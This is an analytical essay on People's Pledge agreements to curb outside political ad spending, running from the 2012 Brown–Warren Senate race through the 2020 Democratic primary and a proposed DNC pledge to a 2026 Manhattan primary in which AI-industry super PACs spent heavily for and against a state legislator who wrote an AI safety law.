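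Outside groups had been attacking both Brown and Warren for months. Bierman (2012), in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*, reported party officials' estimates that groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million against Warren before the pledge. Brown's side expected much more spending, because liberal groups around the country considered electing Warren their top priority. Warren's side worried that attack ads would define her, a first-time candidate, before she had introduced herself to voters.

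### What the candidates agreed

Blue Mass Group (2012), a Massachusetts political blog, published the text of the pledge. Brown had to pay if a group's ads praised him. He also had to pay if they attacked Warren, since he was her only serious opponent and would obviously benefit. Payment was due within three days of the campaign learning the ads' cost, duration and buyer. KUNC (2012), a public radio station, gave the example of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that had already run a $1.8 million campaign against Brown. If the League did the same again, Warren would owe $900,000.

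The pledge applied to television, radio and online ads, including broadcast "issue ads", which praise or criticise a candidate without asking for a vote. Its definition of an outside group included individuals, companies, nonprofits, super PACs and even the parties' own committees. A donor who spent $5 million on television ads through any of them would therefore have cost the favoured candidate $2.5 million.

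The candidates left mail, robocalls and door-to-door canvassing out of the pledge. Ganesh Sitaraman was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted it, and he later analysed it as a law professor. His *Contracting Around Citizens United* (2016) explains that a payment based on cost only works if the campaigns can find out the cost. Television stations keep public logs of the political ads they sell, but a leaflet sent to a few thousand homes is hard to notice, and its cost is even harder to find out. He also thought that candidates who penalised canvassing would in effect be condemning citizens for talking to their neighbours.

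Brown and Warren sent joint letters warning outside groups and asking television and radio stations to turn down the groups' ads, which the stations were free to do. The pledge had no one to rule on violations, and neither candidate expected to enforce it in court, since a lawsuit would probably outlast the campaign. They relied on the press, because reporters were following the race closely and a candidate who refused to pay the penalty would have broken a public promise made only months earlier.

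### A $1 million ad and a $500,000 payment

If a group that favoured Warren spent $1 million on television ads attacking Brown, Warren's campaign would owe $500,000 to a charity that Brown picked. The candidates told the groups in a letter that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help."

Sitaraman gives the example of a campaign with $2 million for ads. If a friendly group spends $1 million and the campaign pays $500,000 to charity, the campaign has $1.5 million left. Voters then see $2.5 million of ads on the candidate's side, $500,000 more than if the group had stayed away. By this count, a 50% payment cancels only half the value of the group's help.

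But a dollar spent by an outside group usually helps a candidate less than a dollar spent by the campaign. Near an election, federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rate, while outside groups often pay much more. If a group pays double the candidate's rate, its $1 million buys airtime that would have cost the campaign $500,000, the same amount the campaign loses under the pledge. If the group pays triple, the candidate ends up with less airtime than before. The group also has to guess at the campaign's strategy.

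The campaign would also struggle to replace the money. In 2012 an individual could give a candidate at most $2,500 for the general election, so a $500,000 payment would use up the maximum contributions of 200 donors. Each payment would bring news stories about who was backing the candidate.

A 100% payment would remove the gain even if a group's dollars were worth as much as the campaign's. But a higher rate also makes it cheaper for a hostile group to drain a campaign's funds by pretending to support it. Sitaraman imagines a group called "Businessmen Supporting Scott Brown" that thanks Brown on television for voting against equal pay legislation. The ad would lose Brown votes among women, and his campaign would have to pay half the ad's cost.

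*The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob 2015) describes a similar trick in a 2008 Arizona race. A gay rights group sent out an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate, hoping to anger that candidate's base, and the opponent received extra money as a result under Arizona's public funding system at the time. Brown and Warren had no real answer to such tricks. They only promised to work together on loopholes, and named sham ads as one.

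### The payments

The pledge led to two payments, both made by Brown in March 2012. A small PAC called the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality ran online ads for him, apparently without knowing about the pledge. Sitaraman puts the amount due at $327. Brown asked the group to stop and sent $1,000 to the Autism Consortium, the charity Warren had chosen.

A few weeks later the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, ran radio ads urging listeners to tell Brown that higher taxes would not lower petrol prices. Brown already opposed the tax increase on oil companies, so Warren's campaign said the ads supported him. His campaign replied that the pledge did not cover issue ads, but it probably did, since its text covers any broadcast ad that "promotes or supports" a candidate. Brown conceded within days and paid $34,545.

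These payments showed that a candidate would keep the promise when it cost little. Nobody found out whether Brown or Warren would have paid $500,000, because no group spent enough to require it. In August a super PAC called Friends of Traditional Banking said it might advertise against Warren, but it stayed out after her campaign wrote to it. News organizations also reported that month that American Crossroads, a super PAC that the Republican strategist Karl Rove had helped found, was planning television ads in Massachusetts, but the group never ran them.

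### Massachusetts and three other Senate races

The main study of the pledge's effects comes from Common Cause Massachusetts, a group that campaigns for limits on political money. Its author, Tyler Creighton, compared the Massachusetts Senate race with three other competitive 2012 Senate races without a pledge. Outside groups accounted for 9% of all spending in Massachusetts. The study's figures for the other states were 47% in Ohio, 62% in Virginia and 64% in Wisconsin, according to the Valley Advocate, a local newspaper.

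According to Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge*, groups with secret donors spent $3.3 million in Massachusetts and between $13.6 million and $19.8 million in each of the other states. In Massachusetts, 36% of the television ads were negative, compared with an average of 84% in the other states. Miller (2013), in *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending*, reported that the study also found outside groups bought no television ads in the race after the candidates signed the pledge.

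The 9% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Brown and Warren spent about $82 million between them, more than the candidates in any other Senate race that year. The outside share would have looked small in any case. Comparing dollar amounts is fairer. Outside groups spent $8 million in Massachusetts and $135 million in the other three states together, an average of $45 million each. If they had spent $45 million in Massachusetts too, their share would have been about 35%. The difference in dollars is still very large, since Massachusetts drew less than a fifth of the average for the other three races.

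### Where the money went

Some of the money moved to activities the pledge did not cover. By the end of October, groups had spent more than $5.6 million on the race, $3.6 million of it for Warren and $2 million for Brown, according to an Associated Press review that WBUR (2012) reported. The money paid for mail, canvassing, robocalls, signs and bumper stickers.

Dooling reported some of these sums in October 2012 for the watchdog site PR Watch. The League of Conservation Voters spent about $200,000 on mail against Brown and $500,000 on getting Warren's supporters to vote. Crossroads GPS, the nonprofit arm of Rove's operation, spent $215,875 on robocalls attacking Warren, after spending more than $1 million on ads against her in late 2011. Americans for Tax Reform, another nonprofit with secret donors, spent more than $400,000 on mail. One union responded to the pledge by switching its internet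 ads from Warren to President Obama, according to The Washington Times (2012).

These sums are small compared with what groups spent in Ohio or Virginia. A group with $5 million for television cannot easily spend it all on leaflets in one state, and most of the big national groups had a dozen other Senate races to choose from.

More of the money probably went to the candidates themselves. Bierman reported that the pledge had helped push both campaigns' fundraising to near-record levels, because donors had few other ways to help. Total advertising stayed high as a result. PBS NewsHour put television advertising at $38 million for about 50,000 spots in Massachusetts and $41 million for about 62,000 spots in Ohio.

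This kind of displacement is much less of a problem for supporters of the pledge, because money given to a campaign comes in capped amounts from named donors and the candidate has to answer for the ads. But people who dislike expensive elections would still object to the contest, which was the most expensive Senate race up to that time.

Wachob, whose organisation opposes most limits on political money, raises the main objection to the pledge, that it gives candidates a monopoly on speech about themselves and leaves voters less informed. Massachusetts voters saw nearly as much advertising as Ohio voters, so they did not lack information in that sense. They did miss ads from anyone with a different agenda, such as an environmental group that wanted to talk about Brown's votes on oil subsidies. Whether that is a loss depends on how honest one expects such ads to be.

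### Can one race show cause?

Creighton's comparison alone cannot show that the pledge caused the difference. Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin were presidential battlegrounds and Massachusetts was not, so national groups had more reason to be active in those three states. Brown and Warren were also among the best fundraisers in the country, and candidates with plenty of money are more likely to sign such a deal and need less outside help.

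The timing is better evidence. Groups spent about $4.6 million on ads before the pledge, then ran no television ads for the last nine months of a close race. They also took care over what the pledge covered. The union changed its ads to support Obama, and Crossroads chose robocalls, presumably to avoid triggering the payment.

Massachusetts held another Senate race in 2013, after John Kerry left his seat to become secretary of state. The Democrat, Ed Markey, asked his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, to sign a People's Pledge. Gomez refused, saying he would take only one pledge, to defend the Constitution. This time outside groups paid for a wave of negative ads, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* describes. Groups on Markey's side accounted for 70% of the outside spending, according to the Center for Public Integrity, so Gomez would probably have done better to sign.

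The 2012 pledge therefore very likely kept outside groups off television. It is less clear how much it improved the campaign's tone, since 36% of the ads were still negative and the candidates might have been relatively polite anyway. No one knows whether it changed the result. Warren won by about seven points, but Dave Carney, a Republican strategist, told Bierman that without the pledge conservative groups would have "pulverized" her over her unproven claims of Cherokee ancestry.

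### Copies from 2013 to 2020

Many candidates proposed the same deal after 2012, but few found an opponent who would accept it. By August 2015, Wachob had counted dozens of proposals but found no other general election for Congress in which both candidates had agreed. WBUR observed in *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) that candidates as often as not used the demand to attack an opponent. Brown himself rejected the pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, and Public Citizen complained about his refusal in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* (2014).

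Sitaraman's analysis helps explain why. A candidate who is short of money won't give up outside help, and neither will one who expects more of it than the opponent. That leaves races in which both candidates can pay for their own ads and each fears that the other will get more outside help. Brown and Warren were in that unusual position.

Pledges were easier to arrange in Democratic primaries, where candidates want to look clean to the same voters, but they did not always work as well there. Before facing Gomez, Markey had signed a pledge with his primary opponent, Stephen Lynch, that extended the 50% payment to mail from outside groups. Groups had still spent nearly $1.3 million on that primary by early April 2013, 93% of it to help Markey, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *People's splurge* (2013). Some of this may have paid for activities the pledge allowed, such as canvassing. Even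 so, it shows that a pledge does not balance a race when one candidate has many more organised supporters.

In Rhode Island's 2014 primary for governor, the three leading Democrats agreed to a stricter version of the pledge. A candidate helped by an outside ad would give its full cost to charity. If the ad helped two candidates, each would pay half. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a referee would settle disputes, though the Massachusetts candidates had not used one. Gina Raimondo, who won the nomination, signed but said she would have preferred a ban on all outside spending. Such a ban would have favoured her, since she had more than twice as much money as either rival.

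In 2020, Representative Joe Kennedy III challenged Markey for his Massachusetts Senate seat and proposed a People's Pledge. Markey had championed the idea in 2013, but the two could not agree on terms, and super PACs advertised for both.

### The 2026 revival

Larry Cohen, a former president of the Communications Workers of America and a longtime DNC official, revived the pledge for the 2026 Democratic primaries. He told The American Prospect that super PAC spending was "polluting the primaries". He also organised an open letter in which donors suggested they might stop giving to candidates who refused to sign the pledge. The possible loss of donations, a pressure missing in 2012, also affects candidates who do not care about bad press.

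The best-known attempt came in New York's 10th District, where Brad Lander, the city's former comptroller, was challenging Representative Dan Goldman. In March, Lander proposed that the candidate who benefited from an outside ad give 50% of its cost to charity if a registered PAC paid for it, or 75% if the money came from what The American Prospect calls a dark-money super PAC.

Goldman proposed instead that both candidates stop all negative messaging and publicly denounce super PAC spending, without either having to pay anything. Lander called this a refusal. Goldman criticised Lander for accepting support from the Working Families Party, which has a super PAC. No super PAC had yet spent money in the race. Lander's offer may have made some hesitate, but outsiders cannot tell.

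Catch Fire Movement's *Candidates who signed the People's Pledge* lists Lander and three other Democrats, who ran for governor of Maine and for House seats in Maryland and Arizona. All four challenged their opponents to join them, but none of the opponents is on the list. Without an opponent's agreement, the pledge is mainly a campaign message. A candidate who makes such payments alone is worse off than before, because they have to pay when outside groups run ads that help them, while their opponent pays nothing.

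### Ten or more candidates

In a large field, attack ads make it hard to tell who has to pay. An attack on one candidate in a two-person race helps the other, but in a ten-person race it may help any of the other nine. Ads that praise one candidate don't cause this problem, because only that candidate has to pay.

Suppose that a group spends $1 million attacking candidate B in a field of ten. Sitaraman considers three ways to divide the bill:

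- **Everyone pays in full.** Each of B's nine rivals gives $500,000 to charity. This could force the poorer candidates out of the race over an ad they had nothing to do with.
- **The rivals split one payment.** Each gives about $56,000. The group's favourite gets most of the benefit for a ninth of the price, so the group has little reason to hold back.
- **Everyone pays the same share of their funds.** If the richest rival has $5 million and pays $500,000, the other eight also pay 10% of what they have.

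Sitaraman prefers the equal share, which keeps poorer candidates in the race and still costs the group's favourite a significant sum. But a supporter of B could exploit it. If the nine rivals have $20 million between them, the supporter could spend $1 million on a weak attack on B and make the rivals give away $2 million.

Republican groups could do the same, since they have not agreed to anything in a Democratic primary and would be glad to see Democrats empty their accounts. Parties already meddle in each other's primaries. In Missouri in 2012, a Democratic group ran an ad that seemed to favour Todd Akin, the Republican many Democrats expected to be easier to beat.

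Five Democrats running for a Massachusetts House seat in 2013 agreed to a compromise. A candidate had to pay when a group ran ads supporting them, or when a group that had endorsed them attacked a rival. If a group that had endorsed nobody attacked a candidate, the others only had to post a notice on their websites for at least 24 hours, with a statement from the candidate under attack. Sitaraman points out that the notice costs almost nothing, so a group could attack freely as long as it endorsed no one. He still calls the compromise perhaps the most workable option for a primary.

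The other obstacle is getting every candidate to agree. In New Jersey's 2013 Senate primary, Frank Pallone asked three fellow Democrats to sign a pledge and none did. In a field of ten or more, at least one candidate will nearly always depend on a super PAC, and one refusal gives the others a reason to back out.

### A payment compared with a denunciation

The DNC can use its debates to get candidates to agree to a pledge. Its pledge requires no payment for outside ads, so the candidates don't have to work out how to divide one. This makes the pledge workable for 20 candidates, but it also removes the payment that made outside groups stay off the air in Massachusetts.

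| | People's Pledge, 2012 | DNC pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Both candidates | Any candidate who wants to debate |
| Cost to A of a $1 million TV ad for A | $500,000 | One statement |
| Cost to A if the same group spends $10 million more | $5 million | Nothing |
| After an attack on B | B's opponent pays | All other signers make a statement |
| TV ads that an individual or company buys | Covered | Not covered |
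| Mail | Not covered | Covered |
| Who settles disputes | The campaigns, under press scrutiny | The DNC |

Under the People's Pledge, the more an outside group spends, the more it hurts the candidate it supports. The DNC requires only one denunciation per group, so a group planning a large campaign has no reason to shrink it.

Donors also learn more from a payment than from a compulsory statement. If a campaign gives away $500,000 because of a group's ads, the group can be fairly sure that the candidate wants it to stop.

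The DNC could probably have required payments, since lawyers who have advised Democrats think even a state party may attach the People's Pledge to its debates. But the original terms would be dangerous in a presidential primary. If a billionaire spent $5 million on ads for a little-known governor, the governor would owe $2.5 million, as much as 714 donors can give at the current primary limit of $3,500 each. A governor who could not pay would lose a place in the debates because of a stranger's ads. An enemy could cause this deliberately by buying ads praising the governor.

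A cap would reduce that danger. The DNC could, for example, require candidates to give half the cost of a supportive ad to charity, up to 10% of their campaign funds, and ask only for a statement after an attack ad. This rule, close to what the five Democrats in Massachusetts agreed to in 2013, would make supportive ads costly to candidates again. But super PACs might then stop praising their own candidates and attack the others instead, because attack ads would carry no financial penalty. The primary might end up with less outside advertising but a higher share of attacks.

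## The 2020 Democratic primary: super PAC disavowals without a penalty

Most of the leading Democrats who ran for president in 2020 began by rejecting super PACs. Nobody could punish a candidate who broke that promise, and by the end of February 2020 the best-known of them had gone back on it. The race is the closest precedent for the DNC pledge because it had a crowded field of Democrats whose promises, like the denunciations planned for 2028, were only statements.

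### Promises in early 2019

Senator Elizabeth Warren called on all the candidates to reject super PACs. Kirsten Gillibrand, Julián Castro and Kamala Harris had done so by late January 2019, The Washington Times reported. By the first debates in June, Warren was one of seven candidates who had rejected super PACs and several other kinds of money, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2019).

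Some of these promises were vague. Reuters' *Democrats swear off big money* describes Gillibrand as opposed to super PACs for individual candidates but silent on super PACs in general. The Harris campaign rejected "Super PAC activity" without saying whether that included Priorities USA, a large Democratic super PAC that was saving its money for the general election.

Super PACs already backed a few candidates. In March 2019 the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, a group allied with Warren, urged Cory Booker and Jay Inslee to demand that the super PACs supporting them disband and refund donors. The committee had its own super PAC but said it would not use it for Warren, according to WHYY's *Democratic pledges against big money come with an asterisk*.

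Candidates who disavowed super PACs often also promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, which cost them little. Hillary Clinton had raised only about $250,000 from corporate PACs in 2016, less than 0.5% of her total, according to *Democrats Keep Rejecting Corporate PAC Money. But Is It Just for Show?* (Bach, 2019). Giving up super PACs, by contrast, could cost a candidate millions of dollars in advertising.

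### Biden and Unite the Country

When former vice president Joe Biden entered the race in late April 2019, a Democratic fundraiser had just filed papers for a super PAC, For the People, to support him. On 27 April Biden's deputy campaign manager, Kate Bedingfield, announced that he "does not welcome support from super PACs" (Levintova, 2019). The group was then inactive for about six months, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Unite The Country* (2020).

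Biden started October with $9 million in the bank, a fraction of what his leading rivals had, according to Pulse Uganda's *Biden Campaign Drops Opposition to Super PAC Support*. On 24 October Bedingfield said in a new statement that it was "not surprising" that people who wanted to defeat Donald Trump were organising in every way the law allowed (Hunnicutt and Bernstein, 2019, *Fundraising slow, Biden softens opposition to super PAC money*). The statement did not explicitly endorse a super PAC, the Associated Press (2019) noted, but Biden's supporters took it as approval. Four days later Larry Rasky, a top aide in two of Biden's earlier campaigns, filed papers as treasurer of the group, now called Unite the Country, according to Reuters (2019).

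Unite the Country had spent $6.8 million by 10 February 2020, according to Kotch (2020) in *Fact Check*. More than $5.5 million of that went to Iowa, the first state to vote, where the group was outspending Biden's campaign on the airwaves, as Truthout reported. Biden still finished fourth there. One real estate magnate gave the group $1 million, about 357 times the $2,800 an individual could give Biden's campaign for the primary.

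The six idle months are some evidence that a disavowal can hold money back. Supporters may not want to embarrass their candidate, and a new super PAC has trouble raising money if the candidate's friends tell donors to stay away. But Biden led the national polls for most of that time, so his supporters may have seen no need to spend.

Other candidates soon had similar help. VoteVets, a veterans' group, endorsed Pete Buttigieg in December and began advertising for him in January. Two super PACs together spent about $540,000 on Andrew Yang. One of them, Math PAC, declared "We hate super PACs" but argued that Yang needed one. Kotch reports that its reasons included the money Warren had transferred from her Senate campaign and an outside group linked to Bernie Sanders.

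### Warren and Persist PAC

Among the candidates who broke their promise, Warren kept hers the longest. In the debate on 7 February 2020, she said that everyone on stage except Amy Klobuchar and herself either was a billionaire or had help from groups that could spend without limit.

Twelve days later a new super PAC, Persist PAC, began running ads for Warren in Nevada, shortly before the state voted. Its founders, progressive women, had decided that Warren had to win under the existing rules before she could change them, and that she might need their help "whether she likes it or not", in the words of Axios' *Sign of the times* (2020). Another group, Kitchen Table Conversations PAC, was advertising for Klobuchar, according to WBUR's *Super PACs Aid Warren, Klobuchar Whether They Like It Or Not* (2020). Super PACs were now supporting the only two candidates Warren had exempted from her criticism.

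When reporters asked Warren on 20 February whether she would disavow Persist PAC, she declined. BuzzFeed News' *Elizabeth Warren Has Reversed On Super PAC Support* pointed out that her website still promised she would disavow any super PAC formed to support her in the primary. In The Hill's *Warren declines to disavow super PAC that supports her* (2020), she offered to lead an effort to give up super PACs if all the candidates joined, but would not accept that "a bunch of people keep them and only one or two don't". She also complained that no other Democrat had gone along with her. Gillibrand, Castro and Harris had made the same promise a year earlier, but all three had since left the race.

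Persist PAC's first ad campaign cost about $1 million, and within two weeks the group had spent nearly $15 million. In The Hill's *The ‘No Super PAC’ oath is dead*, Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $18 million from three super PACs in the two weeks before Super Tuesday, 3 March, when 14 states voted. All three supported candidates who had criticised such groups.

Persist PAC accounted for about four fifths of the $18 million, so the collapse was narrower than the total suggests. The Intercept (2020) reported that Karla Jurvetson, a Silicon Valley donor, gave the group $14.6 million, or 96% of its funds. The group disclosed its donors on 20 March, 15 days after Warren dropped out, having finished third in her own state. Super Tuesday voters therefore could not have learned from its filings who was paying for its ads.

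### The groups behind Sanders

Sanders said throughout that he did not want help from outside groups, but he did not tell his supporters' groups to stop. Asked about them in February 2020, he replied, "It's legal. What can I do?"

These groups were much smaller and spent their money differently. A nurses' union used its super PAC, funded mostly by members' dues, to buy placards and T-shirts. Nine progressive groups formed a coalition, People Power for Bernie, to knock on doors, call voters and organise on campuses. In early February Kotch found that one member, the climate group Sunrise, had spent $49,000 for Sanders through its PAC, and that another, the racial justice group Dream Defenders, had spent about $22,000. By early March PACs had spent more than $1 million promoting Sanders, according to Fischer's article in The Hill.

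Our Revolution, a 501(c)(4) that Sanders helped to start after the 2016 race, drew the most criticism of any group. WHYY reported that it raised $6.8 million in 2016 and 2017 and that its tax forms did not name the source of one $100,000 cheque. It planned no ads for Sanders and relied on volunteers to get his supporters to vote. Common Cause filed a complaint with the FEC in January 2020, citing a federal law that restricts spending by groups a candidate has set up. Our Revolution replied that Sanders had withdrawn from it within weeks of its launch.

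A promise to reject super PACs makes no exception for groups with good intentions, but each candidate's supporters believed that the group backing their candidate should be exempt. Supporters of these groups thought it absurd to compare them with a super PAC funded by a few financiers. They have a point about representation, since a union with thousands of dues-paying members answers to more people than Jurvetson does.

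### Why the promises did not last

Suppose candidates A and B each have $10 million for ads, and each has supporters who would give another $5 million to a super PAC. The table shows the advertising for A, then for B.

| | B rejects the help | B accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A rejects the help** | $10m and $10m | $10m and $15m |
| **A accepts it** | $15m and $10m | $15m and $15m |

If candidate B rejects super PAC help, candidate A can get ahead by accepting it. If B accepts, A has to accept as well to avoid falling behind. B faces the same choice, so both accept and end up level, as they would have if both had refused, except that each is now obligated to donors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each candidate does better by accepting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accepted.

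Voters may punish a candidate for hypocrisy if he publicly rejects super PAC support and later accepts it. That risk is greatest for the first candidate to change position and falls as others follow. Super PAC support also becomes more valuable as a campaign runs short of money. Biden changed his position when he had $9 million left, and Warren changed hers after poor results in the first two states. Sanders could raise millions from small donors, so he had the least to gain from a conventional super PAC.

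The punishment turned out to be mild. Activists criticised Biden's reversal immediately, and Democrats nominated him anyway.

The table also leaves out that a super PAC can spend without a candidate's consent. Brad Smith, a former FEC commissioner who now leads a group opposed to most limits on campaign money, told Bach that anyone who swears not to accept super PAC money is either ignorant or assumes the listener is. Even if 20 candidates all want to keep a truce, one wealthy donor can end it by helping one of them, which gives the other 19 a reason to seek help of their own.

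Michael Bloomberg put the same pressure on the other candidates without a super PAC by spending about $500 million of his own money. Fischer argues that this drove up the cost of campaigning and pushed them towards wealthy donors.

The candidates' wishes still seem to have mattered somewhat. Unite the Country became active only after Biden's campaign dropped its objection, and most of Persist PAC's spending came after Warren declined to disavow it. This timing fits the idea that large donors prefer to spend when the candidate does not mind. It does not prove that either group was waiting for a signal, and Persist PAC began without one.

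### The 2020 race under the DNC pledge

The table shows how the 2028 terms would have applied to the main spenders of 2020 if every candidate had signed the pledge and a rival had reported each group in time. The totals are the ones Fischer gave in early March.

| Who spent | How much | What the pledge would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Persist PAC, for Warren | Nearly $15 million | One statement by Warren |
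| Unite the Country, for Biden | $9 million | One statement by Biden |
| VoteVets, for Buttigieg | More than $3 million | One statement by Buttigieg |
| Big Tent Project, against Sanders | Nearly $5 million | One statement by each of Sanders's rivals |
| Bloomberg, for himself | About $500 million | Nothing |

Under the 2028 pledge, Biden could have denounced Unite the Country once, in November 2019, before most of its ads had run, and stayed in every debate no matter how much it spent afterward. Sanders would have had little to denounce on his own side, because the pledge does not cover placards, canvassing or phone calls.

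Warren might have avoided even the single statement. Persist PAC's ads started on 19 February, the day of one debate, and the next debate was on 25 February. The DNC would have had to receive a complaint and rule on it within those six days. Otherwise, the complaint would have counted towards the 15 March debate, and Warren had left the race by then.

The threat of exclusion would have changed some of what candidates said. Biden's campaign would have had to do more than call his supporters' plans unsurprising, and Warren could not have refused to disavow Persist PAC if a complaint had succeeded before a debate. The rule would also have removed one reason for refusing, the fear of being the only candidate to disavow a super PAC, because every candidate with one would have had to disavow it.

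But Warren's condition was that all the candidates give up super PACs, and the pledge would only have required them to speak out against them. In the example, candidates A and B would both sign a statement, both would still have $15 million of advertising, and neither would gain by persuading a super PAC to leave.

A compulsory statement might even have made real objections harder to recognise. When Biden's campaign rejected For the People in April 2019, donors had reason to believe it because nothing forced him to speak. If the DNC had required him to make the same statement in April and again in November, donors could not have told from it that he had changed his mind.

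A rule excluding every candidate backed by a super PAC would be stronger, but it would have let Persist PAC's founders disqualify Warren from the debates by supporting her.

Pressure from activists may add to the DNC's penalty in 2028. Our Revolution, which once had to defend its own work for Sanders, has promised to track publicly whether candidates speak out or stay silent when super PACs spend for them, according to Common Dreams' *Our Revolution Welcomes DNC Dark Money Pledge* (2026). That could embarrass a candidate who signs the statement and then says nothing more, though similar embarrassment did not stop Biden.

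### Does a denunciation weaken an ad?

The pledge could matter without reducing outside spending if voters trust an ad less after the candidate condemns it. Political scientists have not tested this directly, but they have tested how voters respond to the same ad from different sponsors.

In three experiments reported in *Attacks without consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a negative ad sponsored by a candidate, a party or an independent group. The ads were otherwise identical. Earlier research had found that voters punish candidates who run attack ads. In these experiments, a candidate did better when a party ran the attack, and better still when a group did. Viewers who believed the candidate was the sponsor had the worst impression of the candidate, as Pacific Standard's *Five Studies* explains. The researchers concluded that this was most likely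 because many voters do not connect a candidate with ads that a party or group pays for.

Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov had found a similar result in 2012. When a group that voters had never heard of made an attack, the candidate who benefited faced less backlash than if the candidate had made the attack.

These findings suggest that denouncing an attack ad could help the candidate who benefits from it. Suppose a super PAC that favours A attacks B. Voters may think less of B but are unlikely to blame A, who did not run the ad, and they have even less reason to blame A if A condemns it. The condemnation could backfire if it made voters notice a link between A and the super PAC, but under the DNC's rule all of B's other rivals would sign the same statement, which would hide the link.

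Information about donors seems more promising than condemnation. In another survey experiment, researchers showed people a fictional attack ad and varied its sponsor, whether the group's money came from small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or from the ad itself. When people knew nothing about the donors, an unknown group's ad worked better than a candidate's. Disclosing the donors removed that advantage, but the group's ad still worked as well as the candidate's. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. Dowling and Wichowsky were more doubtful that disclosure would fully remove the group's advantage. Either way, a DNC denunciation does not identify the donors.

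None of these experiments bears closely on the 2020 ads, most of which praised a candidate. Praise carries little risk of a backlash against the candidate, so the main advantage of having a group run the ad disappears. A denunciation also doesn't contradict what such an ad tells voters. Someone who learns from a super PAC that Biden has long experience can still believe it after hearing that Biden dislikes super PACs. Participants in the experiments were also certain to see the information about the sponsor, whereas a voter in Iowa might see an ad 20 times and never hear of a statement on the DNC's website.

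Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing the same ad to three groups of Democratic voters. They would tell one group that the candidate had denounced the ad, tell another that the party had required the denunciation, and tell the third nothing. Any difference between the first two groups' responses would show how much the DNC loses by making the denunciation compulsory.

The number of candidates matters too. In a general election, a voter put off by an attack has to cross party lines to punish the attacker, but in a primary the voter can choose another Democrat. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral race and a survey experiment with invented candidates. In both, an attack by one candidate on another helped the third, who had stayed out of it. They studied attacks by candidates, but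 a group's attack may do less damage to the candidate it favours. Still, a super PAC that attacks one rival in a field of 20 cannot be sure that its own candidate will pick up that rival's voters. Praising its candidate is safer, and the DNC pledge requires only one statement from the candidate in response.

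## New York's 12th District in 2026: AI money on both sides of one primary

In the 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, a super PAC spent more than $8 million attacking one candidate, Alex Bores, without backing any of his seven rivals. Bores, a New York state legislator, had written one of the country's strictest laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and people with large investments in the AI industry paid for the attacks. Other super PACs, partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, spent more than twice as much to support him. On 23 June Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, a fellow legislator who had co-sponsored the same law.

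The pledge did not apply to this race because the DNC had not yet published it and it covers only presidential primaries. But the same groups could advertise in the 2028 presidential race, and one can apply the pledge's terms to the sums they spent on Bores.

### The law that made Bores a target

The 12th District covers upper and midtown Manhattan. It is so Democratic that the primary in effect chose the successor to the retiring Jerry Nadler. According to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Bores had worked as an engineer at Palantir, a data company, and said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement.

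His law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, applies only to the largest AI developers. According to Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, each company must publish a yearly plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its systems and disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. The state attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that make false statements. Bores and his co-sponsor in the state senate first wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. They cut these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's law.

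Leading the Future, the super PAC network behind the attacks, announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December. The network had opposed the original version and accepted the weaker one, but it targeted Bores anyway. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told Janssen that the donors wanted every member of Congress to see that regulating them would mean "complete political destruction".

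Justice Stevens described this kind of threat in his *Citizens United* dissent. A legislator in another state who has read about Bores may drop an AI bill without anyone buying ads there. It would be very hard to prove that the threat was the reason. Even in New York, where the threat was public and the fines fell by 90%, the sponsors had an ordinary reason for the change, since companies prefer similar rules in both states.

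### The donors and what they wanted

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a large venture capital firm, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. It denies opposing regulation and says Congress should take the lead. It works through one super PAC for each party, and one of them, Think Big, attacked Bores.

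Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs Public First, which he and others created to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws until federal rules are strong enough to replace them. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC that supported Bores. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the group had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations and was not simply Anthropic's tool. He described the fight as one between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

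At least two smaller super PACs also backed Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, is behind one, You Can Push Back, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). The other, Dream NYC, had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from one Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026).

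News reports often simplified the race to OpenAI against Anthropic. Anthropic gave its money as a company, while the Brockmans gave as individuals. Employees of both companies also gave to Bores. Transformer lists 56 contributions totaling $186,000 from people at Anthropic and 21 totaling $57,500 from people at OpenAI.

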